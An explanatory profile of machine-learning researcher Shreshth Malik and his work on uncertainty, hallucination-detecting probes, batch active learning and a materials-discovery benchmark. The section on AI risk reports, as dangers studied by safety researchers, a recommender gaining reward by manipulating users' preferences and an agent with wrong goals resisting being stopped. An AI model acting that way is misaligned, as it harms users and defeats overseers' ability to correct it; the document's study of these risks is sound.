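# Shreshth Malik: research on uncertainty, data collection and scientific machine learning

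## Education, doctoral work and stated interests

Shreshth Malik is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford. Most of his papers apply neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, to the physical sciences. Their subjects include the products of furnace reactions, planets around other stars and the density of the upper atmosphere. He has also worked on methods for choosing training data and, in a supporting role, on detecting false statements by large language models. Much of his work deals either with the cost of scientific data, which is often high, or with how far scientists can trust the predictions they act on.

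### Training and posts

Malik holds master's degrees in Physical Natural Sciences from Cambridge and in Machine Learning from University College London (UCL), according to OATML's profile *Shreshth Malik*. His early research was on materials, with Alpha Lee at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department. In *Materials Graph Transformer predicts the outcomes of inorganic reactions with reliable uncertainties*, Malik, Goodall and Lee (2020) trained a model to predict the main product of heating a mixture of solids. He also worked with Humanloop, a London software company, and David Barber, a machine-learning professor at UCL, on the practical difficulties of active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which data points people should label next.

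In 2021 Malik began a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). His supervisors are Yarin Gal, who leads the group and is best known for work on uncertainty in neural networks, and Stephen Roberts of the engineering department. Malik also belongs to Oxford's Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funds the centre, and Malik acknowledges its grant in his 2025 and 2026 papers. OATML still described him as a doctoral student after ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted his 2026 paper.

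During his doctorate he was a researcher on FDL-X, a NASA-backed programme. OATML does not date that post, but it fits well with a 2023 workshop paper in which he and four co-authors used images from a NASA solar observatory. He sat on the programme committees of two workshops in 2023, one on drug discovery and one on computational biology. Outside research, he has worked in venture capital and management consulting, and with several technology startups.

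Malik's most recent affiliation is with Diffractive Labs, a company registered in London on 26 June 2025, according to CorpSignals' directory entry *Diffractive Labs Ltd*. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark for automated materials discovery, lists the company as an affiliation for five of its seven authors, including Malik and Gal. The benchmark's code is in the company's public repository. Diffractive describes its project as an "AI Material Scientist that autonomously learns from real-world experimentation" and has advertised for founding staff in simulation, laboratory work and language models. According to *About Diffractive Labs*, on the graduate jobs site Gradcracker, the company runs its own experiments and feeds the results back into its models. The paper doesn't give Malik's job title, and the company's recruiting page doesn't name anyone.

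### What he says he works on

Malik's stated interest is in the problems that keep machine-learning systems from being used outside the laboratory, where people would have to rely on them. OATML describes him as motivated by applications in the sciences and mentions physical inductive biases, data-efficient learning and differentiable simulation in particular.

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model before training, and a physical inductive bias comes from a law of nature. For instance, heating a mixture cannot create new elements. Malik and colleagues therefore gave their 2020 model a fixed rule that excludes any element missing from the ingredients, except oxygen, which the air can supply. The model doesn't have to learn this rule from examples and cannot break it on unfamiliar input, but a wrong assumption is hard to correct with data.

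Data-efficient learning means reaching a given accuracy with fewer labels or labels that are easier to obtain. In chemistry, one label may take a day at the bench or hours of computing, so the choice of the next experiment matters a great deal. Active learning is one way to make that choice. Another approach to data efficiency is to accept lower-quality labels, such as volunteers' judgements, when there are too few experts to look at everything.

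A differentiable simulation is a physical calculation written so that a computer can work out how much the result would change if any one input changed slightly. This makes it possible to fit the simulation to measurements. Suppose a ball thrown at 45 degrees lands 40 metres away and the speed of the throw is unknown. Ignoring air resistance, the range is $v^2/g$, so a guess of 18 metres per second gives 33 metres, which is 7 too short. The derivative, $2v/g$, shows that each extra metre per second adds about 3.7 metres. Raising the guess by 1.9 makes the simulated ball land at 40.4 metres, and another round would bring it closer. Neural networks are also trained using derivatives, with smaller steps and far more unknowns. A researcher can therefore put a network inside a simulation, to represent the part of the experiment that nobody can write down as an equation, and fit the network and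 the physical quantities together.

### Uncertainty and entropy

To use a system "with confidence", people need some measure of when it is likely to be wrong. Many models output probabilities. For example, a program that examines a star's brightness record might put the chance of a planet at 0.8. These probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of the stars it scores at 0.8 have planets. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated and give high scores to wrong answers.

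Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because nobody need wait for the toss to know the result.

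High entropy can come from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance or noise in the data, or from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge and which more data can remove. For example, suppose one coin is known to be fair and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, each equally likely. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is one half for both coins, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. The trick coin's uncertainty is epistemic because one toss shows how every later toss will land. The fair coin's is aleatoric because even a thousand tosses don't make the next one easier to predict. Uncertainty about a dip in starlight too faint to distinguish from the star's flicker is also aleatoric, and the remedy, if there is one, is a better instrument.

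Most real cases mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and entropy can separate them. Take a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.75, which gives a total entropy of 0.81 bits. If someone revealed which coin it was, the remaining entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one. The average, 0.5 bits, is the aleatoric part. The difference between the total and this average, 0.31 bits, is the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the toss and the identity of the coin, which is how much one would learn, on average, about which coin it is by seeing the toss. The epistemic part is more useful to anyone paying for data, since an experiment with a noisy result can have a high total entropy even when one would learn almost nothing from it.

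A neural network has no short list of possibilities to average over, so researchers approximate one. A common method is to train several copies of a network from different starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Malik and colleagues used this method in 2020, with the variance among the copies' predictions as their measure of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence because copies trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

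### Papers

OATML lists seven papers from Malik's time in the group. With the 2020 paper from Cambridge they make up the following record.

- 2020: *Materials Graph Transformer*, first of three authors, with Rhys Goodall and Alpha Lee, predicts the products of reactions between solids.
- 2022: *Discovering Long-period Exoplanets using Deep Learning with Citizen Science Labels*, a workshop paper, first of four authors, with the astronomers Nora Eisner and Chris Lintott and with Gal, trains a planet detector on volunteers' judgements.
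- 2023: *BatchGFN*, a workshop paper, first of eight authors, with Salem Lahlou, Yoshua Bengio and Gal among the others, proposes a way to choose whole groups of data points for labelling.
- 2023: *High-Cadence Thermospheric Density Estimation enabled by Machine Learning on Solar Imagery*, a workshop paper, first of five authors, with James Walsh, Giacomo Acciarini, Thomas Berger and Atılım Güneş Baydin, estimates the density of the upper atmosphere from pictures of the Sun.
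- 2024: Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, a workshop paper with Malik as fifth of six authors, detect likely errors by a language model from its internal state.
- 2025: Malik, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Long-period Exoplanet Discovery by Combining Deep Learning and Citizen Science*, extend the 2022 work to a full journal article, with Malik first of eight authors.
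- Undated in OATML's list, which places it between the papers of 2025 and 2026: *Hybrid Physics-Machine Learning Models for Quantitative Electron Diffraction Refinements*, in *Nature Communications*, first of six authors, with Tiarnan Doherty and Paul Midgley, combines a simulation with neural networks to work out crystal structures.
- 2026: *MADE*, at ICML, first of seven authors, with Doherty, the materials scientist Aron Walsh and both supervisors, tests programs that search for new stable compounds.

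Malik is first author of seven of the eight papers, and six of those seven are about a problem in the sciences. By convention in machine learning, the first author is the person who did most of the work and the last is the supervisor, though few papers give details. Malik and colleagues do give them in the exoplanet article, stating that he led the project, wrote the code, carried out all the experiments and wrote the text, while Lintott and Gal started the project and Eisner supplied the volunteer data and the astronomy. The language-model paper has no such account, but his place in the middle of the author list suggests that he did a smaller share of the work. Four of the eight are workshop papers, which are shorter and often report unfinished work.

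### Statements on AI risk

Malik's University of Oxford and OATML profiles contain the same sentence, which lists "mitigating short/long term AI risk" as a further interest and says he collaborates with the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the group in late 2020. At the time, Carey worked at the institute and Everitt at the AI company DeepMind.

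The group studies what an AI system has reason to do, given the goal that its designers set. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, which has one point for the system's decision, one for the reward it should maximise and others for facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), gives the example of a program that recommends content. In the diagram, a path runs from the program's recommendations through users' preferences to its reward, so the highest-scoring strategy may be to change those preferences. One remedy is to calculate the reward using the preferences users would have had if shown harmless content, so that changing their actual preferences does not increase the program's reward.

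Carey and colleagues listed Malik as one of thirteen members of the Causal Incentives Working Group in July 2023, but he was not one of the presenters. The members' list in the May 2024 slides for *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) does not include him. The group's list of papers from 2019 to 2024 includes none by him.

Malik is the last of eight named authors on *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, which opened a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They argue that artificial agents pose a distinct danger because gaining influence over the world helps with many different goals. An agent with the wrong goals might resist being stopped, whereas an asteroid on course for Earth would not resist being pushed aside. They also worry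 that people will lose control of their own decisions as they delegate more of them, and raise the possibility that some artificial agents might deserve moral consideration. The post sets out a programme for the whole group and contains no new results. Malik is not named as an author on the second post, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, or on the later *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues.

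His other published comments on the subject are in the MADE paper's impact statement, a short passage on social consequences that ICML asks authors to include. Malik and colleagues wrote of a growing need to assess "the benefits and risks of handing over research autonomy to AI systems". They suggested that benchmarks like theirs can reveal risks by showing how an agent behaves and makes decisions before anyone deploys it, and that good measures of success matter if agents are to pursue scientific goals that people share. The statement is by all seven authors, five of whom list an affiliation with a company that is building an autonomous AI scientist. The benchmark only partly supports the suggestion about revealing risks. It records each choice an agent makes, which a reader could inspect for trouble, but its scores measure how many stable compounds the agent finds, how quickly it finds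 them and how varied they are. An agent that found them by objectionable means would score just as well.

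## Detecting language-model errors with semantic entropy probes

Malik's one paper on language models is about hallucinations, plausible-sounding but false or arbitrary statements. He and five colleagues at OATML looked for a low-compute way to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

### Semantic entropy

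A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. The entropy of the exact wordings is a poor guide to error, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would count as three outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning before calculating entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined the method and tested it more widely.

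The calculation starts with about ten sampled answers, which another language model compares. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these two stay apart. It is enough to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a group of its own. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

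$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N} .$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose that seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Marseille. The shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which sum to an entropy of 0.80 nats. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

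Malik and his co-authors used this discrete version of the measure. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models that outsiders can use but not inspect. Another version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

Grouping can separate answers that belong together or combine answers that don't. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave a full date and sometimes only the year. The comparison put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. In the 2024 post that accompanied the paper under the same title, OATML describes the opposite mistake, in which "brain" and "central nervous system" were grouped together although the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

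Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets and six models, and scored it by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

The drawback is that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, by OATML's estimate, which counts both the extra answers and the comparisons. In the University of Oxford announcement, Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. But *Semantic Entropy Probes*, which he co-authored, starts from the premise that a five- to tenfold increase in computing is "a major hurdle" to practical use.

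### How the probes work

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a language model holds at a given layer and word position. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one property from those numbers. An accuracy probe, for example, learns from answers labelled right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues instead trained their probes on semantic entropy, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

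For each training question, the model generates one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and the researchers store a hidden state from that run. They then randomly sample ten more answers from the model and calculate the semantic entropy of these ten. They label each question "high" or "low" using the threshold that minimises the total squared distance between each score and the average of its group. For scores of 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.0, a threshold between 0.3 and 1.8 gives a total of 0.065, while any other split into two groups gives more than 1.7.

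The probe itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

All the sampling happens during training. Afterwards the probe needs only a hidden state, which the model calculates anyway, and a sum that takes almost no time. (For their summary results the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, picking the layers that did best on familiar questions.)

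The researchers tested probes on the model's hidden state near the end of the answer and at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Predictions made before the answer were only slightly worse, so a system could decline a question or look something up without first generating an answer.

According to the paper's contribution note, Kossen conceived the project and wrote the paper, while Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Malik played a supporting role early in the project. He explored and refined the idea with Kossen, Muhammed Razzak and Lisa Schut in a hackathon, where they got encouraging first results, and he made all the plots for the first version.

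### Results in 2024

Kossen, Han and colleagues used four question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences) and NQ Open (real Google searches). The five models they tested, all from 2023 or 2024, were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. They asked the models for answers of a few words in some experiments and a full sentence in others.

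The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the top scores are less impressive than they look. The authors note that BioASQ contains many yes–no questions, which leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can do well there just by recognising the form of the question.

To check that the probes weren't relying on accidents of this sort, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage from which it could easily work out the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, equivalent to going from about six equally likely meanings to fewer than two. The probe had not been trained on questions with passages, yet its estimated chance of high entropy, mostly around 0.9 without the passage, also fell. This is good evidence, but the researchers report no trial with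 an irrelevant passage, which would have shown whether any added text lowers the estimate. They also don't explain why the same model gets 64.8% on TriviaQA without a passage elsewhere in the paper, rather than 26%.

Entropy probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the kind of question they were trained on, with average differences of less than three AUROC points (hundredths) either way. On unseen question sets, the entropy probes did better for every model. They led by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 for Llama-2-7B, which all gave short answers. They led by 6.2 points for Llama-3-70B, which gave full sentences, and by 7.9 and 2.2 for Llama-2-70B, which did both. Full semantic entropy, which uses ten extra answers, still beat both kinds of probe.

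The paper describes the test on unseen questions in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the researchers trained on one question set and tested on the others. According to the caption of a chart comparing layers, they trained on every set but one and tested on the one left out. The appendix supports the main text for the averages in the tables and bar charts. Each probe was trained on a single set, and the result for a set is the mean over the probes trained on the other three. The appendix does not cover the layer-by-layer curves. The difference matters because a probe trained on one narrow set is especially likely to pick up its quirks. Anyone deploying an accuracy probe would train it on all their data, and the gap might then be smaller.

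### Is entropy easier to read than truth?

Kossen, Han and colleagues suggest that entropy probes generalise better than accuracy probes because entropy is a property of the model itself. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the outside world, and accuracy labels may be noisy, so the model's hidden state need not contain that information. As evidence, they show that entropy probes predict entropy better than accuracy probes predict accuracy.

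That makes entropy an easier target, but not necessarily because it is internal. The yes–no questions could also explain it, as could poor marking. For short answers, the researchers judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared ways of labelling the training data and got the best accuracy probes when a language model judged the meaning of each answer. The 2024 paper used such a judge, GPT-4, only for full-sentence answers, where the entropy probes' lead was smaller on average. That would be expected if bad labels had held the accuracy probes back, although the models also differed in size.

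An easier target doesn't guarantee better error detection. An entropy probe estimates entropy from the hidden state and uses that estimate to predict error, and it can lose information at both steps. On familiar questions, these losses seem to have cancelled out the advantage of the easier target. The authors also offer a simpler explanation for the results on unseen questions, that accuracy probes learn which topics a model is good at, which helps little on other topics. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

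### Confident errors

The main objection to semantic entropy is that it misses wrong answers that a model gives every time. If the training data repeat a common misconception, all ten sampled answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar conceded this in a University of Oxford (2024) press release: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Farquhar and colleagues reply that they aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning and lies told in pursuit of a reward, which they think need other remedies. They also argue that confabulations account for a large share of errors. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers could in principle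 detect every kind of mistake, but in their tests it averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy.

The reply is fair as a definition, but it leaves open how many errors fall outside it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, no better than guessing, and 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest. The poor result is nearly true by definition, since the researchers had selected errors with no variation in meaning. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary.

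Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy probes still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained on the same question set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on a different one. So the hidden state contains some sign of these errors that repeated sampling misses. Across nine models of different sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The count probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Tan and colleagues sampled with less randomness than the 2024 papers did, and some of the "consistent" errors might have varied with more randomness.

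An entropy probe has the same weakness, since its training label for a question the model consistently gets wrong is "low". A second model can help, because it often doesn't repeat the error. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through another model, trained an accuracy probe on that model's hidden states and averaged the two probes' scores, with weights chosen on separate data. For probes tested on familiar question sets, this raised the range on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The method requires an extra run through a second model, but this takes far less computation than generating ten new answers.

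### Later work on cheap detection

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on seven newer models with three to eight billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and the open-ended questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They applied their probes at the end of the question, before the model generated an answer. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting a wrong answer.

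| Method | Extra answers needed in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy probe | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Entropy probe | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Distilled model | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The entropy probe did fairly well on TriviaQA, where it scored less than five points below full semantic entropy, the method it imitates. But the accuracy probe was better on both datasets, and on MMLU it also beat full semantic entropy. There is little reason to prefer an entropy probe when labelled answers are available and new questions will resemble the labelled ones. These figures are not evidence for or against the main claim of 2024, which was about unfamiliar questions.

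The distilled model in the last row is Phillips and colleagues' own proposal. They turn each sampled answer into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and train a small network to predict from the hidden state how the points will spread out. The network's output is a density $q(z)$, a mixture of bell curves over that space, and the uncertainty score is

$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z)^2 \, dz ,$$

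which is low when the density is concentrated in one place. It detects errors less well than a probe but allows other checks. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, the density exposed the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. It separated right answers from wrong ones at only 0.52 to 0.62, so it mostly captures what sort of answer to expect.

Other work confirms that accuracy probes generalise poorly to new domains. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), probes on hidden states lost 0.299 AUROC outside their training domain. Phillips and colleagues' distilled model lost only 0.04 to 0.05 when moved between TriviaQA and MMLU. The contrast fits the 2024 claim that uncertainty over meanings generalises better than correctness, but the studies used different data and the distilled model started from a lower AUROC. Some probes do generalise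 well. *How well do truth probes generalise?* covers many ways of training probes to tell true statements from false ones, and about a third of them kept more than 80% of the accuracy that training directly on the new data would have given.

The choice of layer may matter as much as the choice of target. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that most layers work about equally well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the early and final layers get much worse while the middle ones still work well. Kossen, Han and colleagues had picked layers by their results on familiar data, which for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B led them to use the last five layers for the entropy probes and a set near the middle for the accuracy probes. The entropy probes outperformed the accuracy probes despite this disadvantage, and might have done even better with middle layers.

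Srey and colleagues compared probes on 19 kinds of internal signal, using seven question sets and five models, and trained every probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Simple linear probes on hidden states were hard to beat on data similar to their training data, and needed only 128 to 256 labelled examples to become useful. On unfamiliar data, probes on compressed signals, such as the probabilities of the top few candidate tokens, lost less performance. The researchers then took probes trained on short questions and tested them on individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. The best did about as well as semantic entropy from five samples, but the ranking changed from model to model, and some combinations of signal and subject performed close to chance. Asking a model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer generally made probes worse,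 and longer reasoning only partly reversed this, so probes may be less reliable on models that reason at length.

Four of Malik's 2024 co-authors have since moved towards predicting truth directly. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that probes applied to a single long answer do about as well as methods that need many. Asking the model whether it is right works less well. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that this had some success on short answers but scored only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones.

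All these probes need access to hidden states, which companies seldom give to users of their commercial models. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output probabilities for one answer. It takes the average and the highest entropy over the answer's tokens, converts each to its rank in a reference distribution and combines the two ranks. Srey and colleagues also ran one model's claims through a second model and probed the second model instead, much as Tan and colleagues did. The models that wrote the claims were open, but Srey's team suggests that this approach could lead to a way of checking closed models.

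Full semantic entropy remains an option where mistakes have serious consequences. According to OATML's profile *Jannik Kossen*, a team including Kossen and Gal tested it on questions from British specialist examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology, and it identified uncertain responses better than perplexity, a standard measure based on word probabilities. Errors are harder to manage in agents, which chain together many model and tool calls, because an early error can spoil every later step and slow checks at each step add up. Phillips and colleagues propose using a fast entropy estimate to decide when an agent should stop or search for evidence, and using the predicted density to filter what it retrieves, but their experiments covered only single questions. Retrieval also reintroduces the problem of confident errors. In the 2024 test, a passage containing the right answer lowered the predicted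 entropy, and a passage containing a wrong answer might well do the same.

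## Choosing which data to collect next

Uncertainty estimates can also show where more data would help. In active learning, an algorithm starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round, it picks points from the pool and sends them for labelling to an oracle, which is any costly source of true answers, such as an expert, a simulation or an experiment. Researchers then retrain the model before the next round.

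Malik is first author of two papers in this area with different goals. BatchGFN chooses groups of data points from which a model can learn as much as possible. MADE tests programs that search for new stable materials, where an accurate model is useful only if it helps find more of them.

His earlier project with Humanloop and David Barber was also about active learning, but none of Malik's eight papers reports its results. Humanloop built an active-learning platform for language data. Raza Habib, its chief executive, wrote that finding the most valuable data is a hard research problem that most teams don't have time for. The platform was meant to find that data for them and retrain the model automatically as labels arrived.

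### The batch problem

A standard rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) scores each point $x$ by the mutual information between its label $y$ and the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\text{score}(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta] .$$

This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, as in the earlier coin example, so a point that is uncertain only because of noise gets a low score.

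The rule suits a project that collects one label per round, but retraining after every label is slow, and annotators and laboratories usually handle many items at once. The ten highest-scoring points often resemble each other, so a batch made up of them can be repetitive. If a digit-reading model is unsure about smudged 8s, the batch may consist mostly of them, and the last few labels will add little to the first. OATML's *Human in the Loop* (2019) presents BatchBALD, which avoids this by scoring the batch as a whole.

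BatchBALD's score is the joint mutual information, the amount that all the labels together would reveal about the model. Malik, Lahlou and colleagues (2023), in *BatchGFN*, calculated it for a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a bell curve at each point and keeps track of how strongly the values at different points vary together. Here it has an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{MI} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det\!\left(\mathbf{I} + \frac{\mathbf{K}}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

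where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the variances and covariances of the points in the batch, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose two points each have a variance of 1 and the noise variance is also 1. If their values are uncorrelated, the determinant is $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the joint information is 0.69 nats. If the correlation is 0.9, the determinant is $4 - 0.81 = 3.19$ and the information falls to 0.58 nats. BALD gives both pairs a score of 0.69 because it adds the points' separate scores of about 0.35 each. Measuring one point twice still gives 0.55 nats, more than the 0.35 from a single measurement, because averaging the two readings reduces the noise.

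There are about $3 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose 10 points from 2,000, far too many to score. BatchBALD builds its batch greedily, at each step adding the point that most increases the joint information. This batch always has more than half the information of the best possible batch, but BatchBALD takes a lot of computation.

### BatchGFN

BatchGFN trains a neural network to build the batch instead. It uses a generative flow network, a type of model that Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2021 for making objects piece by piece. The network starts with an empty batch and adds one point at a time until the batch is full. Training aims to make the chance of producing each full batch proportional to a reward,

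$$R = \exp(\mathrm{MI}/T) .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the network favours the best batches. At $T = 1$, it should draw the uncorrelated pair 1.1 times as often as the correlated one. At $T = 0.1$ the ratio is about 3, and at $T = 0.01$ it is about 80,000.

The "flow" is easiest to picture as water. Suppose the pool contains three points, A, B and C, and a full batch holds two. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C is uncorrelated with either. At $T = 0.1$ the rewards are 1,024 for AC, 1,024 for BC and 330 for AB. A total of 2,378 litres leaves the empty batch and divides at each choice, so that every full batch receives its reward in litres. Each pair can form in two orders. If each order carries half of the pair's water, 677 litres go to A as the first choice, 677 to B and 1,024 to C. The network should therefore pick C first 43% of the time, and after picking A first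 it should add C 76% of the time.

In a realistic problem nobody can list all the batches and work backwards, so the network has to learn the flows from samples. For a step from a partial batch $s$ to a larger one $s'$, the flows are consistent if

$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s') ,$$

where $F$ is the amount of water passing through a batch, $P_F$ is the chance of taking the step forwards and $P_B$ is the share of the water in $s'$ that came from $s$. For a full batch, $F$ equals the reward. Training penalises departures from this balance. Malik and colleagues used a version that checks stretches of several steps at once, which makes training more stable.

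They tested the method on artificial, noisy measurements of a wavy one-dimensional curve. When the pool was small enough to list every possible batch, the network drew batches roughly in proportion to their rewards. With 2,000 points in the pool, 10 labelled points to start from and batches of 10, its batches contained about as much joint information as BatchBALD's. For active learning, the researchers drew 20 batches in each round and kept the best. The resulting models had about the same error as those trained with BatchBALD, and clearly less than those trained with BALD or random selection.

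Drawing one batch from a trained BatchGFN took only about 10% less time than running BatchBALD. That figure is for a single draw and excludes training, whereas the active-learning test used 20 draws after 5,000 training steps. The authors expect a much larger advantage for models that have no exact formula for the joint information. BatchBALD must then estimate it by random sampling, which takes orders of magnitude more computation, while drawing from a trained BatchGFN takes the same amount as before. But BatchGFN would need similar estimates as rewards during training, so much of the extra computation would shift to training. The authors suggest looking for rewards that are faster to compute in such cases.

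Each round of labels also changes the rewards, so the network needs further training. To shorten that training, the researchers used the current model to generate labels for likely next batches and trained the network in advance on the resulting rewards. In a test with a pool of 50 points and batches of 3, this took far fewer training steps than starting from scratch. They left larger pools, longer sequences of rounds and data with more dimensions to future work, and none of Malik's later papers addresses any of these.

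### How MADE works

MADE is a set of simulated searches for new crystals. A program receives a list of chemical elements and the known compounds of those elements. It proposes a crystal by specifying its composition (the proportions of the elements) and structure (the arrangement of the atoms). An oracle returns the crystal's formation energy, which is its energy per atom relative to the pure elements. MADE then adds the crystal to the known set, and the program keeps proposing crystals until it has used up its queries.

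A compound is thermodynamically stable if no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. On a plot of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, while pure A and pure B have zero energy by definition. A mixture of AB and pure A with three A atoms for every B atom then averages −0.30 eV per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B with an energy of −0.25 eV per atom is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so it could lower its energy by separating into A and AB. If its energy were −0.40 eV per atom instead, A₃B would be stable and would lower the hull, which might leave other compounds above it.

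By default, MADE accepts crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. This includes metastable compounds, which are not the lowest-energy option but may last long enough to be useful. The A₃B crystal at −0.25 would count, though it would fail the stricter threshold of 0.01. To count, a crystal must also differ from every known crystal and every earlier proposal by more than a slight distortion.

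Malik and colleagues measure each program against a baseline that picks compositions and atomic positions at random. The acceleration factor is the number of queries the baseline needs to find a given number of compounds, divided by the number the program needs. If the baseline needs 40 queries to find four compounds and the program needs 10, the factor is 4. The enhancement factor is the number of compounds the program has found after a given number of queries, divided by the number the baseline has found. If the program has found 20 compounds and the baseline has found four, the factor is 5.

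The main experiments used intermetallics, which are ordered compounds of metals. They covered ten ternary, ten quaternary and ten quinary systems (combinations of three, four and five elements), with five runs per system and 50 queries per run. The starting compounds came from the Materials Project, a public database.

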